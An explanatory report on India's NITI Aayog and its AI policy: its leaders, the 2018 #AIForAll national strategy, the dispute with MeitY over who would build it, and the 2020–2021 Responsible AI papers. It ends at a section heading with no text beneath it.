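# NITI Aayog and India's AI policy: its leaders, the 2018 National Strategy and its stance on regulation

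## NITI Aayog and the people who led its AI work

NITI Aayog, the National Institution for Transforming India, is the Indian government's policy think tank. The prime minister chairs it, and its staff advise the central government and the states on economic and social policy. They also wrote much of India's early policy on artificial intelligence: a national strategy in June 2018 under the slogan #AIForAll, two papers on responsible AI in February and August 2021, and a paper on facial recognition in 2022. The Cabinet had set up NITI Aayog in a way that left these documents without legal force.

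### From Planning Commission to think tank

A Cabinet resolution of 15 March 1950 set up the Planning Commission, India's previous planning body. It drew up national plans and helped decide how much development money the states received. Narendra Modi's government scrapped it in August 2014, as The Hindu reported. On 1 January 2015, the Cabinet Secretariat (2015) published the resolution replacing it with NITI Aayog.

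The Cabinet reasoned that India had outgrown central planning. In its view, the states no longer wanted to be "mere appendages of the Centre", markets drove more of the change, and government should act as an "enabler" and do less itself. The Cabinet also wanted to separate the strategy of governing from the process, and it gave the new body the strategy. It also wrote in the resolution that no foreign model can simply be transplanted to India, which has to find its own, a line that would fit in the later AI papers.

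NITI Aayog was created by a Cabinet resolution rather than an Act of Parliament, so the Cabinet could replace it as easily as it replaced the Planning Commission. The resolution gives it the functions of advising, forming partnerships, helping to settle disputes between departments and monitoring government programmes. It has no power to make rules, issue licences or impose penalties. In its manual, NITI Aayog (2025) describes itself as the Planning Commission's "successor in interest", with the Ministry of Planning answering to Parliament for it.

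NITI Aayog did not inherit its predecessor's role in allocating money. It has no ability to influence annual allocations or budget proposals, according to the Indian Economic Service's *NITI Aayog (National Institution for Transforming India)*, a profile by the government's own cadre of economists. An expensive idea therefore needs a ministry to adopt it and the finance ministry to pay. For AI, the most important ministry is the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on technology regulation. BasisPoint Insight's *NITI Aayog Needs Major Overhaul, Focus Shift to Stay Relevant*, a critical commentary, says that all of the institution's recommendations are purely advisory and that final policy does not always reflect them.

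NITI Aayog is an advisory body, so nobody is obliged to act on its papers, but it includes people who can. Every state's chief minister has a seat on the Governing Council, and the prime minister can nominate up to four Union ministers as members. *Goodbye Planning Welcome NITI* (2015), a brief from ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore, counted seven cabinet ministers in the first line-up, including the prime minister.

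The prime minister appoints a vice chairperson, who leads the full-time organisation. Members each look after a group of subjects and ministries. The chief executive officer (CEO) serves a fixed term with the rank of Secretary, the top grade of the civil service. Responsibility for AI is divided among them. When NITI Aayog (2026) redistributed the work in May 2026, the member Abhay Karandikar got information technology and relations with MeitY, while the Frontier Technology Hub, the unit for emerging technologies under Debjani Ghosh, stayed directly under the CEO. Under the rules that NITI Aayog (2025) issued a year earlier, a note for the Cabinet went from officials to the responsible member, then through the CEO to the vice chairperson for final approval.

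### Papers, guidelines and laws

Despite its title, NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* is a discussion paper, meaning that it sets out ideas for comment without committing anyone to them, including its publisher. Amitabh Kant, then CEO, called it a discussion paper in the introduction, offered it as an "essential pre-read", and explained that it deliberately left out execution and cost until wider consultations had taken place. Some later drafts had even lower status. NITI Aayog's *Working Document* on enforcement, which went out for comment in late 2020, had a disclaimer that its content "does not necessarily reflect the views of NITI Aayog".

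A government guideline tells companies or officials how a ministry or regulator wants them to behave. Ignoring it is not in itself an offence, but the body that issued it may have powers of its own and can follow up with stricter measures. Parliament makes laws, ministries make rules under them, and courts enforce both. NITI Aayog can publish discussion papers as it likes and help ministries draft guidelines, but it can only make recommendations about laws.

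Under self-regulation, companies set and follow their own standards without a legal duty to do so. Under risk-based regulation, the rules grow stricter as the likely harm from a use of AI grows, so software for sorting holiday photographs might face no requirements while software for allocating hospital beds faces many. A scheme can combine the two by sorting uses of AI by risk and leaving compliance voluntary at every level. In the passages that appear in Deccan Herald's *Niti Aayog proposes setting up oversight body for AI*, the late-2020 draft called for both a "flexible risk-based approach" and an oversight body that might have an advisory role. "Risk-based" in a NITI Aayog paper therefore does not necessarily mean binding rules.

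### The chief executives

The first CEO, Sindhushree Khullar, had run the Planning Commission's secretariat and left in December 2015, before AI was on the agenda. Kant, then the top official in the industry department, filled in on "additional charge", meaning that he held the post alongside his own. He was appointed CEO on 17 February 2016 and was to take up the post full-time when he retired from the department at the end of that month, according to Eastern Mirror. His two-year term was extended three times, according to Outlook Business' *Parameswaran Iyer Appointed As CEO Of NITI Aayog*. He left on 30 June 2022 (NITI Aayog, 2022).

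Of the five people who have run the organisation since 2016, Kant has the most substantial record on AI. The technology news site FactorDaily traced the government's serious work on the subject to a meeting he chaired around mid-2017. The finance minister, Arun Jaitley, then assigned NITI Aayog a national AI programme in the 2018–19 budget speech, and Kant signed the introduction to the strategy that followed. According to *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a note by the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in, he also promised a task force to carry out the strategy's suggestions quickly. Both responsible AI papers of 2021 appeared while he was in charge.

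Parameswaran Iyer, who has little personal record on AI, took over as CEO on 11 July 2022. He was known for his work in sanitation. Business Standard's *Parameswaran Iyer, who handled Swachh Bharat, takes charge as Niti CEO* credits him with leading the campaign that built more than 90 million toilets in rural India. About seven months into his two-year term, the government sent him to Washington as an executive director of the World Bank, a move that Editorji's *B V R Subrahmanyam is new Niti Aayog CEO* reported in February 2023.

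B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, a former commerce secretary, became CEO on the afternoon of 24 February 2023, according to NITI Aayog's (2023) notification. (His NITI Aayog profile gives the 25th, presumably his first full day.) A one-year extension carried him to 24 February 2026. During his tenure the Frontier Tech Hub became the centre of the institution's AI work, and he helped launch its roadmap "AI for Viksit Bharat", named after the government's goal of a developed India by 2047. Governance Now's *NITI Aayog deploys AI to navigate the way to Viksit Bharat* reports that the finance minister and the electronics minister also attended the launch. This is a fuller record than Iyer left, but helping to launch the roadmap doesn't establish how much of it was Subrahmanyam's work. The BasisPoint commentary criticised the hub's showcase of frontier technology, saying it appeared to be a collection of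 positive stories with a "tenuous at best" connection to NITI Aayog's work.

The Department of Personnel and Training (2026) gave Nidhi Chhibber additional charge as CEO on the day Subrahmanyam's term ended. She already headed NITI Aayog's evaluation office and had earlier chaired the national school examinations board, according to Free Press Journal's *Nidhi Chhibber Gets Additional Charge As NITI Aayog CEO* (2026). She was caretaker CEO for a little under six months, and she too has almost no public record on AI.

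Anurag Jain has been CEO since 17 August 2026, with a term of two years or until further orders. He trained as an electrical engineer and once served as information technology secretary of the state of Madhya Pradesh, according to Business Standard's *Who is Anurag Jain, the new NITI Aayog CEO succeeding BVR Subrahmanyam?* (2026). His official NITI Aayog profile focuses on a bank-account programme for the poor and a national infrastructure plan, and contains nothing about AI policy. By December 2026 he had been in office for less than four months.

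### The vice chairpersons

Rajiv Kumar was vice chairman when NITI Aayog published its responsible AI work. In his foreword to the first paper, from February 2021, he presented it as a roadmap for encouraging adoption and building public trust (NITI Aayog, 2021). Suman Bery succeeded him, under an approval dated 22 April 2022 (NITI Aayog, 2023). Bery stayed for four years and was on stage at the launch of the "AI for Viksit Bharat" roadmap.

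On 24 April 2026 the Cabinet Secretariat (2026) announced Ashok Lahiri, an economist, as his replacement, together with five full-time members. Lahiri was still in the post on 17 November, when he set out plans for a $30–40 trillion economy, according to IANS's *NITI Aayog unveils roadmap for $30-40 trillion economy by 2047* (2026). Rajiv Gauba was the only previous full-time member to stay, according to World Trade Scanner, and he had joined only the year before. V.K. Saraswat, a defence scientist and a member since January 2015, was among those who left. So apart from the prime minister, nobody in the top posts at the end of 2026 had held one when the strategy or the 2021 papers were published.

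### Anna Roy

Anna Roy, a career government economist one level below the leadership, provided what continuity there was. She signed the acknowledgements of the 2018 strategy, as "Advisor (Industry)", and of both 2021 papers. FactorDaily called the strategy the "Roy-led discussion paper", and Roy explained it to the site's reporters. Readers could comment on the enforcement draft, released in late 2020, until 15 January 2021, preferably by writing to her official email address. *Ms. Anna Roy*, an official biography from SIDBI, a state development bank for small firms, credits her with leading the teams behind the strategy, the responsible AI papers and the approach paper on AIRAWAT, a proposed shared computing platform for AI. Such biographies tend to be generous, but the signatures and press coverage are consistent with this one.

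Anna Roy's background was in finance. She took a master's degree in economics at Delhi University and joined the Indian Economic Service in 1992. According to her service record, the Indian Economic Service's *Anna Roy*, she started with three months at the old Planning Commission in 1993, then worked in the finance ministry and civil aviation and held a senior post in financial services. She moved to NITI Aayog as an adviser on 1 June 2016, about a year before Kant's first AI meeting. She became a senior adviser in January 2019, returned to the adviser grade in November 2020, and became a senior adviser again in July 2021. She has held the rank of Principal Economic Adviser since 25 January 2024.

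As Roy rose, responsibility for AI passed to others. Her SIDBI biography, from her time as senior adviser, describes her as heading both data management and frontier technologies. By May 2026, Ghosh's hub was handling frontier technology and Roy had kept data management. NITI Aayog (2026) listed her in its telephone directory of 18 June as programme director for data management, urbanisation, and research and networking. She also ran the Women Entrepreneurship Platform, a NITI Aayog scheme for women who start businesses. That was her main role at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where she announced training for 150 women-led AI startups, according to IANS's *Summit should establish India as leading AI player globally* (2026). Her service record gives 31 August 2026 as her retirement date, but it is unclear whether she left then or received an extension.

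### The drafters and their outside help

The team was small. In the 2018 acknowledgements, Roy thanked colleagues Arnab Kumar, Punit Shukla, Aalekh Sharan and Tanay Mahindru for their part in the writing, and Avik Sarkar, Ashish Nayan and Kartikeya Asthana for their inputs. *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), the second responsible AI paper, had two NITI Aayog authors, neither of whom appears in the 2018 acknowledgements.

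Roy named more outside contributors to the strategy than drafters. The contributors included the chipmakers Nvidia and Intel, IBM, the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture, the software industry association NASSCOM, and P. Anandan's team at the Wadhwani Institute for AI, a research institute in Mumbai. She thanked Accenture again for a "special contribution" to producing the report. The main partner for the responsible AI papers was the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings. According to the Forum's *Emerging Technologies* (2020), its Indian technology centre organised a workshop in December 2019 and then facilitated the wider consultation. Satish and Syal acknowledged the centre as "Knowledge partner".

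The acknowledgements in the 2018 strategy list IBM as a contributor but not Microsoft or Google, whose connection to NITI Aayog was through projects. FactorDaily reported that the government saw partnerships with all three companies as critical to its AI push. NITI Aayog was in talks with Microsoft and a medical startup about screening diabetics for eye disease, and it was already working with IBM on a pilot project to forecast crop yields in ten districts.

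Companies with AI products and services to sell had access to the handful of officials writing the country's first AI strategy, and some of the results suited them, such as applied research centres with a leading role for private firms. Roy told FactorDaily that industry was "much better" at that kind of work. But lobbying isn't needed to explain the preference for private partners, because the Cabinet had wanted government to be an enabler since 2015. Roy and Kant also argued that business left to itself would neglect fields like farming, and that the state had to take a larger part. That argument would be unexpected from officials serving industry's interests, although a company hoping for government contracts might not have objected to it. The companies' traceable contribution is modest, consisting of several diagrams in the strategy's introduction to AI that credit Accenture or Nvidia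 as their source. Establishing more would require the earlier drafts or the minutes of the meetings, because an acknowledgements page shows who took part but not whose wording was kept.

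## The 2018 national strategy and what became of it

In his budget speech of 1 February 2018, Jaitley gave NITI Aayog a national AI programme that was to include research and the development of applications, according to Business Standard's *Budget 2018* (2018), which quoted him. A week later a committee of senior civil servants asked NITI Aayog for a strategy and told it to consult ministries, universities and companies, according to SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018). The strategy came out on 4 June. By late July MeitY had set up four AI committees of its own, so two arms of the government were planning for the same technology, and in 2019 they quarrelled over it.

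### The case for #AIForAll

NITI Aayog wrote the strategy knowing that India was far behind in AI. According to a count based on LinkedIn profiles, India had 386 of the world's 22,000 AI researchers with doctorates, and conversations with leading scientists suggested that fewer than 50 people in the country were doing serious research. Indian AI startups had raised $87 million in 2017, against more than $28 billion for Chinese ones. NITI Aayog hoped to turn this lag into a "late-movers' advantage". India would adapt technology that others had pioneered to its own needs while building up its basic research.

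The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence was also meant to benefit other countries. A tool for diagnosing tuberculosis that worked in Indian clinics could later be used in Southeast Asia or Africa, and the strategy said that solving a problem for India meant solving it for 40% of the world. It called this the AI "garage" for developing economies. For the domestic gain, it relied on an estimate from Accenture, which had also helped produce the report, that AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth by 2035.

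NITI Aayog chose five priority sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transport. It picked fields where it thought private firms alone would not deliver what society needed, and left out banking and manufacturing, where companies were already buying AI. The consultancy McKinsey, for example, had ranked farming in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the potential value of AI, and NITI Aayog took this as a possible reason why business stayed away and the state had to step in. But the ranking could also mean that AI has less to offer farmers, which would weaken the case for state intervention.

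The executive summary lists five barriers: too little expertise, poor access to usable data, high costs combined with low awareness, weak rules on privacy and security, and a lack of collaboration. A longer list in the body adds patent rules that gave inventors too little incentive.

### Research centres, a supercomputer and a market

NITI Aayog proposed two kinds of research centre. A Centre of Research Excellence (CORE) would do basic research at an established institution, such as one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, which would have to apply and show that it had the staff. An industry-led International Centre for Transformational AI (ICTAI) would turn the results into products for one of the priority sectors. A company called "ICTAI Inc.", with a majority of independent private-sector managers, would choose which ICTAIs to fund. Each ICTAI would have one corporate partner, which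 could own a share of it. In return, the partner would get good training data, computing facilities and visibility with the government.

Kant's introduction put costs and execution aside, but the research chapter estimates some costs. A CORE might need Rs 50–100 crore (a crore is ten million rupees), and an ICTAI Rs 200–500 crore of seed money over five years, partly from private partners. The document does not give a total cost or a timetable, or name a ministry responsible for either type of centre.

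Both kinds of centre would share AIRAWAT, a cloud computing platform with a capacity of 100 "AI petaflops", a measure of how fast a machine performs the calculations that neural networks need. The specification is credited to Nvidia, whose chips such a machine would probably use. This is a more significant sign of a company's influence than the diagrams in the chapter explaining what AI is.

The strategy proposed a National AI Marketplace for trading data, annotation work and finished models. For example, a scanning clinic with thousands of medical images but no AI staff could obtain its patients' consent and offer the images on a data market. Workers on an annotation market would label them, with professionals checking the difficult ones. A startup that had engineers but no images of its own would then train a model on them and sell it to hospitals on a market for finished models. NITI Aayog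 wanted to run the data market on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, because a copied dataset is worth as much as the original and sellers would need a record of who had bought what. But a ledger records only the sales made through it and can't stop a buyer from giving the file to someone else.

The National Strategy argued that the government was not equipped to build such markets. It said the government should set rules on consent, anonymisation and accuracy and leave the rest to private operators, though the government might build a first platform to get things started.

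NITI Aayog took the idea of a "CERN for AI" from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had called in 2017 for an international AI laboratory like the particle physics centre in Geneva. It imagined a network across many countries, in which governments and the largest technology companies would fund work on general AI, explainability and ethics. Although it is an advisory body, NITI Aayog offered to coordinate the initial funding.

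### Ethics, privacy and liability

NITI Aayog began the ethics chapter by arguing that officials, judges and managers have biases too, so an algorithm that weighs more information might well discriminate less than they do. It still wanted much higher standards of privacy and protection for AI tools. Until better techniques arrived, it proposed looking for bias in each use, assessing its effects and reducing it. Most AI systems were "black boxes", meaning that nobody could follow how they got from input to result. NITI Aayog wanted explanations that users could understand and saw little point in publishing code that few customers could read.

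The 2018 strategy's firmest recommendation was a data protection law. A committee under the judge B.N. Srikrishna was already drafting one, and NITI Aayog endorsed its seven principles, including informed consent, collecting no more data than necessary, and deterrent penalties. NITI Aayog also wanted rules for individual sectors, citing Japan and Germany, which had made rules for robots and self-driving cars. However, the table of government actions at the end of the strategy lists only sectoral "guidelines" that officials would work out with industry. The other privacy measures, such as international standards and self-assessment by developers, were voluntary. Most of what NITI Aayog proposed for AI itself therefore depended on cooperation rather than legislation.

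The ethics councils also had a narrow reach. Each research centre would have one, and together the councils would define standard practice, modelled on OpenAI's charter, and monitor whether the centres followed it. They would not have overseen a bank buying credit-scoring software from an ordinary company.

On liability, the drafters wanted to move the debate away from whom to blame and towards finding the component that failed, as air accident investigators do. They then put forward "one possible framework" in four parts:

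- Courts would apply a negligence test instead of strict liability. Under strict liability a supplier pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence test the victim has to show carelessness. NITI Aayog linked the test to self-regulation, with developers assessing possible damage at every stage of their work.
- Safe harbours would remove or limit the liability of a developer that had taken appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve its product.
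- Each party at fault would pay only its own share of the damages. The alternative is joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them.
- Victims could sue only over actual harm. Someone whose medical records had leaked, but who had not yet suffered any loss, would have no case.

The rule on shares would determine who bears the loss when one of the parties at fault is insolvent. In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses diagnostic software that misses a tumour, and the patient's loss comes to Rs 1 crore (Rs 10 million). A court finds the hospital 30% at fault for ignoring a warning and the developer 70% at fault for poor testing, but the developer is insolvent and pays nothing. Under proportionate liability, the patient collects Rs 3 million from the hospital and bears the other Rs 7 million. Under joint and several liability, the hospital pays the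 full Rs 10 million and is left with a worthless claim on the developer for Rs 7 million.

NITI Aayog had a reason to protect the hospital. The strategy was meant to bring diagnosis to places without doctors, and a hospital that might have to pay for a supplier's mistakes could refuse to use the software. But the hospital, unlike the patient, chose the supplier and could have asked it for proof of insurance. The proposal includes no compulsory insurance or compensation fund for patients.

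The negligence test is harder to defend because it fits poorly with the rest of the chapter. If nobody can tell how a system reached its result, a patient will struggle to prove that someone was careless in building it. Investigations like those into air accidents could help, but they depend on investigators having access to the wreckage, and the National Strategy proposed no equivalent for AI. NITI Aayog may have had doubts too, since the liability framework is missing from the strategy's table of government actions.

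### What the critics got right

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian research group, welcomed the strategy but listed many gaps. In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues objected that the strategy left out manufacturing, services, defence and the needs of disabled people. NITI Aayog explained in the strategy that it had excluded manufacturing because business was already investing there. It gave no reason for leaving out disability, although an earlier government task force had made it one of ten priority areas and it fits a strategy about inclusion better than most of the topics covered.

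Some of the criticism on privacy went too far. Abraham and colleagues complained that the strategy had no discussion of data minimisation and did not engage with a right to explanation. NITI Aayog did mention both, data minimisation as one of the Srikrishna principles and the right to explanation as a feature of French law, but it did no more than mention them. Their criticism of self-regulation was stronger. They argued that India had no robust industry bodies to enforce it, and they preferred binding standards that industry would write and a privacy commissioner would approve and enforce. They also wanted to postpone any safe harbour until proper testing standards existed for uses such as healthcare and transport. This is a good objection, because without such standards nobody can say which steps count as "appropriate".

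SFLC.in's *Welcome AI!*, published three weeks after the strategy, raised a related worry that safe harbours might not work in cases of gross negligence. Under the strategy's terms, a grossly negligent developer would not qualify for one, so the difficulty is again who decides whether a developer qualifies. SFLC.in also found the sector plans remote from Indian conditions because soil-monitoring tools would need investment on farms and training for farmers, and public schools lacked the equipment for automated tutors. Kant had already said in the strategy's introduction that execution would wait until after wider consultation, which explains the lack of detail but does not show that the plans were feasible.

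Both groups feared that making algorithms easier to patent would favour large companies over the startups that NITI Aayog hoped to help. The drafters had called the patent regime unattractive and proposed a task force to change it, but did not say whether algorithms should be patentable. Both groups also objected to the chapter on smart cities, which proposed using surveillance systems and social media monitoring for public safety. Abraham and colleagues acknowledged that NITI Aayog had recognised the effect on privacy, but criticised it for not insisting that such surveillance be lawful.

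The most serious criticism was of the "garage" idea. NITI Aayog had advertised India as an ideal test-bed and a "playground" for companies from around the world when the country had no comprehensive privacy law. CIS replied that the government should not pursue leadership by using Indians as test subjects for technologies with unknown effects. The strategy recommends a privacy law but does not require it to be in place before testing begins. SFLC.in made the same point about the data market and wanted a robust law in place first.

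### The fight over who would build it

In early 2019 MeitY promised a national AI centre by July. The interim budget in February also included the centre, but the minister did not name a department to run it, Alawadhi and Roychoudhury reported in Business Standard. In May NITI Aayog circulated a Cabinet note asking for Rs 7,500 crore over three years for five COREs, 20 ICTAIs and AIRAWAT, under a task force headed by one of its members, according to Business Today's *Niti Aayog pushes for Rs 7,500-crore proposal for AI platform, research institutes* (2019). The request was in line with the strategy's published prices, at which the 25 centres would cost between Rs 4,250 crore and Rs 10,500 crore, excluding AIRAWAT.

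MeitY proposed a much smaller programme. Most reports put its cost at Rs 400 crore, though Electronics For You's *Finance Ministry Finally Clears NITI Aayog’s Rs 7,000 Cr AI Plan* gives Rs 470–480 crore. At a meeting of ministries in August 2019, MeitY officials complained that the two plans overlapped and asked the finance ministry to intervene, according to Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY’s Conflict Over AI Mission*. A NITI Aayog official retorted that AI "cannot be a monopoly of one ministry", Entrackr reported.

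For a while NITI Aayog seemed to be winning. The Expenditure Finance Committee, which vets large spending proposals, cleared about Rs 7,000 crore, though the money now had to last until 2024–25. An official expected NITI Aayog to become the "line ministry" for the programme, according to Analytics India Magazine. But the plan still needed the Cabinet's approval, and in October the government set up another committee instead. K. VijayRaghavan, the principal scientific adviser, chaired it, and the other members were the CEO of NITI Aayog and the top officials of MeitY and the science department. Hunt (2019), in *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles*, described its task as removing duplication and deciding which agency would do what.

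NITI Aayog kept planning while the committee deliberated, and in January 2020 it published *AIRAWAT*, a paper with far more detail than the strategy had offered. *AIRAWAT* proposed one central facility, hosted by an academic institution and paid for by the government as a public good. A contractor chosen by open tender would build it within six months of financial approval. In the introduction, Anna Roy compared the facility to UPI, India's shared digital payments system, on which many companies had built products. *AIRAWAT* rejected commercial cloud services because of worries about data sharing and unpredictable costs, and left the facility's price to be set by the bidding.

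The paper promised more computing power than India's top 20 supercomputers combined, and parity with Europe and Japan. Both comparisons make the plan look better than it was. Supercomputer rankings count high-precision calculations, while AI petaflops count simpler ones that neural networks can use. By NITI Aayog's account, Japan's ABCI managed 37 high-precision petaflops and 550 AI petaflops. At that ratio, AIRAWAT's 100 AI petaflops would come to about 7 high-precision petaflops, roughly what India's two fastest machines could already do together. ABCI was also more than five times as powerful as the planned AIRAWAT.

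The decision later in 2020 went against NITI Aayog. MeitY would carry out the AI mission and NITI Aayog would help with planning, according to Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*. This was close to the division of labour the Cabinet had set in 2015. The two bodies' roles did overlap, and a think tank running 25 research centres and a supercomputer would have been doing a ministry's job. The decision also led to delay, as no programme on the scale of the 2019 request followed for almost four years.

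### What came of the proposals

In March 2024 the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, and placed it under MeitY. The total is 38% higher than NITI Aayog's 2019 request, but the annual average is about Rs 2,070 crore, less than the Rs 2,500 crore NITI Aayog had wanted. The mission put computing first. By October 2025 it had lined up 38,000 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, and offered them at a subsidised Rs 65 an hour, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025). Its original target was 10,000.

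It is hard to establish how much of this goes back to the strategy. A government page, NeGD's *AI for All*, credits NITI Aayog with laying the foundation of India's AI governance. The AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* treats the IndiaAI Mission as apparently separate from the earlier national mission and complains of general confusion. The IndiaAI Mission closely resembles the strategy in content, with shared computing, datasets and fellowships in both, and the government has set up sector centres alongside the mission. But any government planning for AI in 2024 would have considered computing power and data, even without the 2018 strategy.

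The data protection law has an even weaker link to NITI Aayog, since the Srikrishna committee started work before the strategy came out. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, and the government issued rules under it in 2025. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) covers the Act's provisions on notice, consent and children's data, and a constitutional challenge to it. The Act did at least come before AIKosh, the mission's data platform, as SFLC.in had asked.

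The tally below uses the Press Information Bureau's figures for the mission.

| Proposal of 2018 | Outcome | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Built | Act of 2023, rules of 2025 |
| National AI Fellowships | Built by MeitY, in changed form | Places for 500 doctoral fellows and 13,000 other students; just over 200 students had received money by July 2025 |
| AIRAWAT | Built by others, in changed form | C-DAC, a research body under MeitY, installed a machine of that name in Pune in 2023; the mission's 38,000 processors now meet the wider need |
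| 20 ICTAIs | Built by others, in changed form | Government centres of excellence for health, agriculture and sustainable cities, with a fourth for education announced in 2025 |
| National AI Marketplace | Built by MeitY, in changed form | AIKosh, a library of over 3,000 datasets and 243 models, without the markets for data and annotation |
| COREs and their ethics councils | Dropped | The mission's seven parts include no network of basic research centres |
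| CERN for AI | Dropped | Absent from both the 2019 request and the mission |
| Four-part liability framework | Dropped | Never reached the strategy's own list of actions |

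## The Responsible AI papers, 2020 to 2022

NITI Aayog lost the AI programme to MeitY in 2020 but kept working on responsible AI, which needed consultation more than money. It published a draft on principles in July 2020 and a draft on enforcement late that year. The final papers followed in February and August 2021, and in November 2022 NITI Aayog applied their principles to facial recognition at airports. The final papers are firmer than the drafts on what government should demand when it buys AI, but weaker on who would check compliance.

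### The July 2020 draft

The first draft, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll*, was a set of slides for an expert consultation on 21 July 2020. According to SFLC.in's *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI*, NITI Aayog released it on 30 July, gave the public until 10 August to comment, and later extended the deadline to 28 August. The slides already contained the seven principles of the final paper. NITI Aayog argued that many harms from AI were not new and that existing laws covered most of them, though those laws would have to adapt. It added that a few uses might need their own rules, such as requiring a state agency that used AI for administrative decisions to explain how it reached them.

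CIS viewed this draft more favourably than the 2018 strategy. In *Comments on the Working Document*, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon called the draft the first policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights. They said earlier ones had paid lip service to vaguer notions like "ethical AI".

The February 2021 paper closely matches some of CIS's requests. CIS wanted AI that enables fundamental rights and doesn't force people to trade, say, privacy for welfare payments. The draft's core principle was that AI should be "used beneficially", and the final paper changed this to AI designed "in a manner that enables fundamental rights". CIS also pointed out that the user of a police facial recognition system is an officer, but the system affects the people in front of the camera. NITI Aayog then replaced "users" with "relevant stakeholders" in its passage on explanations,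 and counted people affected by a decision among them. It did not say whose comments it had used, so CIS's influence is likely but unproven.

In the most far-reaching request, Mohandas and colleagues asked NITI Aayog to consider a moratorium on AI wherever the potential for harm was high and nobody could yet predict the effects, including in policing and the courts. Neither final paper includes a moratorium. They also wanted contracts with private developers to set terms for liability and audits, and to warn that a court challenge might force disclosure of the source code. The August paper calls for liability terms in procurement documents but does not mention source code.

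### From the Constitution to seven principles

In the February paper, NITI Aayog started from harms, matched them to constitutional rights, and drew its principles from the rights. It sorted the harms into two groups. "Systems considerations" concern people who deal with a particular AI system, and there are seven:

- Developers may not understand a system well enough to use it safely in new surroundings. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking at the background.
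- The people involved may not be able to find out why the system made a particular decision.
- The system may be biased against some groups.
- Wrong decisions may exclude people from services or benefits.
- With many parties involved, it may be impossible to hold anyone accountable.
- The system may expose personal data.
- Attackers may manipulate the system or its data.

The two "societal considerations", job losses and malicious uses such as psychological profiling, affect even people who never use the system. NITI Aayog's example of malicious use was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook data on up to 87 million people, about 562,000 of them in India. On jobs, it mostly recommended more research and training.

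The bridge to the Constitution is a doctrine called constitutional morality. Under it, judges follow the values of the Constitution over prevailing social attitudes, especially when a majority's attitudes threaten a minority's rights. The Supreme Court relied on it in *Navtej Johar*, the 2018 judgment that decriminalised gay sex. (NITI Aayog also credits the Supreme Court with *Naz Foundation*, but that was a Delhi High Court judgment of 2009, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2013.)

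NITI Aayog then went through the relevant articles. Article 14 guarantees equal treatment to people in the same position. Articles 15 and 16 prohibit discrimination on grounds such as religion, caste and sex, while allowing affirmative action. Article 21 protects life and liberty, and courts have read rights to privacy and healthcare into it. The seven principles are:

1. **Safety and reliability:** AI should work as intended, with monitoring throughout its life and compensation for unexpected harm.
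2. **Equality:** it must treat people alike when their relevant circumstances are alike.
3. **Inclusivity and non-discrimination:** it should not deny anyone an opportunity because of identity or unfairly exclude people from services, and everyone should be able to afford to challenge an adverse decision.
4. **Privacy and security:** only authorised people should have access to the data used for training.
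5. **Transparency:** developers should record how a system works and open it to outside audit as far as possible.
6. **Accountability:** everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system is responsible for their actions and should assess its risks.
7. **Protection and reinforcement of positive human values:** AI should promote such values and not disturb social harmony.

The derivation works well for the second, third and fourth principles. The second nearly restates Article 14, the third's list of protected characteristics comes from Articles 15 and 16, and the fourth follows from the right to privacy under Article 21. The derivation works badly for the seventh, because constitutional morality protects minorities from the majority, while a majority can easily describe a minority's complaint as a disturbance of social harmony. NITI Aayog did not explain whether constitutional morality or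 social harmony should take priority when they conflict.

The Constitution's protection is also limited because fundamental rights mainly bind the state. A citizen can therefore rely on them more against a welfare department than against a private lender. NITI Aayog partly recognised this when it wrote that anti-discrimination law would cover decisions made with AI, particularly where the organisation using the AI already had a legal duty to be unbiased.

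The paper covers only narrow AI, which NITI Aayog defined as systems designed to solve specific challenges that would ordinarily require experts in a field. It expressly excludes artificial general intelligence, which could match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. The paper therefore covers a tumour detector, but not a system that could do many kinds of work or that people might be unable to control.

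### Catching fraud without stopping treatment

NITI Aayog's best example of the principles in practice comes from PM-JAY, India's public health insurance scheme, which pays hospitals directly. An AI system flags suspicious claims and sends the reasons to a state anti-fraud unit, whose staff investigate. A flag doesn't delay the patient's treatment, but the scheme withholds payment from the hospital until the staff have resolved their queries.

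The National Health Authority, which runs the scheme, also included this caution in its tender. Bidders could earn 8% of the marks for showing their system could learn from feedback to reduce false positives (honest claims flagged as fraud). Part of the winner's pay depended on the share of true positives, and the contract set a minimum number and value of frauds to detect.

Suppose the minimum is 200 frauds and the ratio is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, the reading that best fits the aim of few false positives. Vendor A flags 250 claims, of which 225 (90%) are fraudulent. Vendor B flags 1,000 claims and catches 400 frauds (40%), but it holds up payment on 600 honest claims, compared with A's 25. A earns the higher variable payment even though it catches fewer frauds. Without the minimum, a vendor could score 100% by flagging only ten blatant cases.

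The arrangement mainly serves the principles of safety and inclusivity, because a mistake by the software can't deprive a patient of an operation. It also serves accountability, since officials make the final decision, and transparency to some extent, since they see the system's reasons. It does less for equality, because a system with few false positives overall could still make most of them at small rural hospitals. In the self-assessment guide at the back of the same paper, NITI Aayog told developers to calculate error rates for different groups, but it mentioned no such requirement in its account of the tender. Hospitals that often wait for their money might also become reluctant to admit PM-JAY patients, which would bring back some of the exclusion.

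### How to enforce the principles

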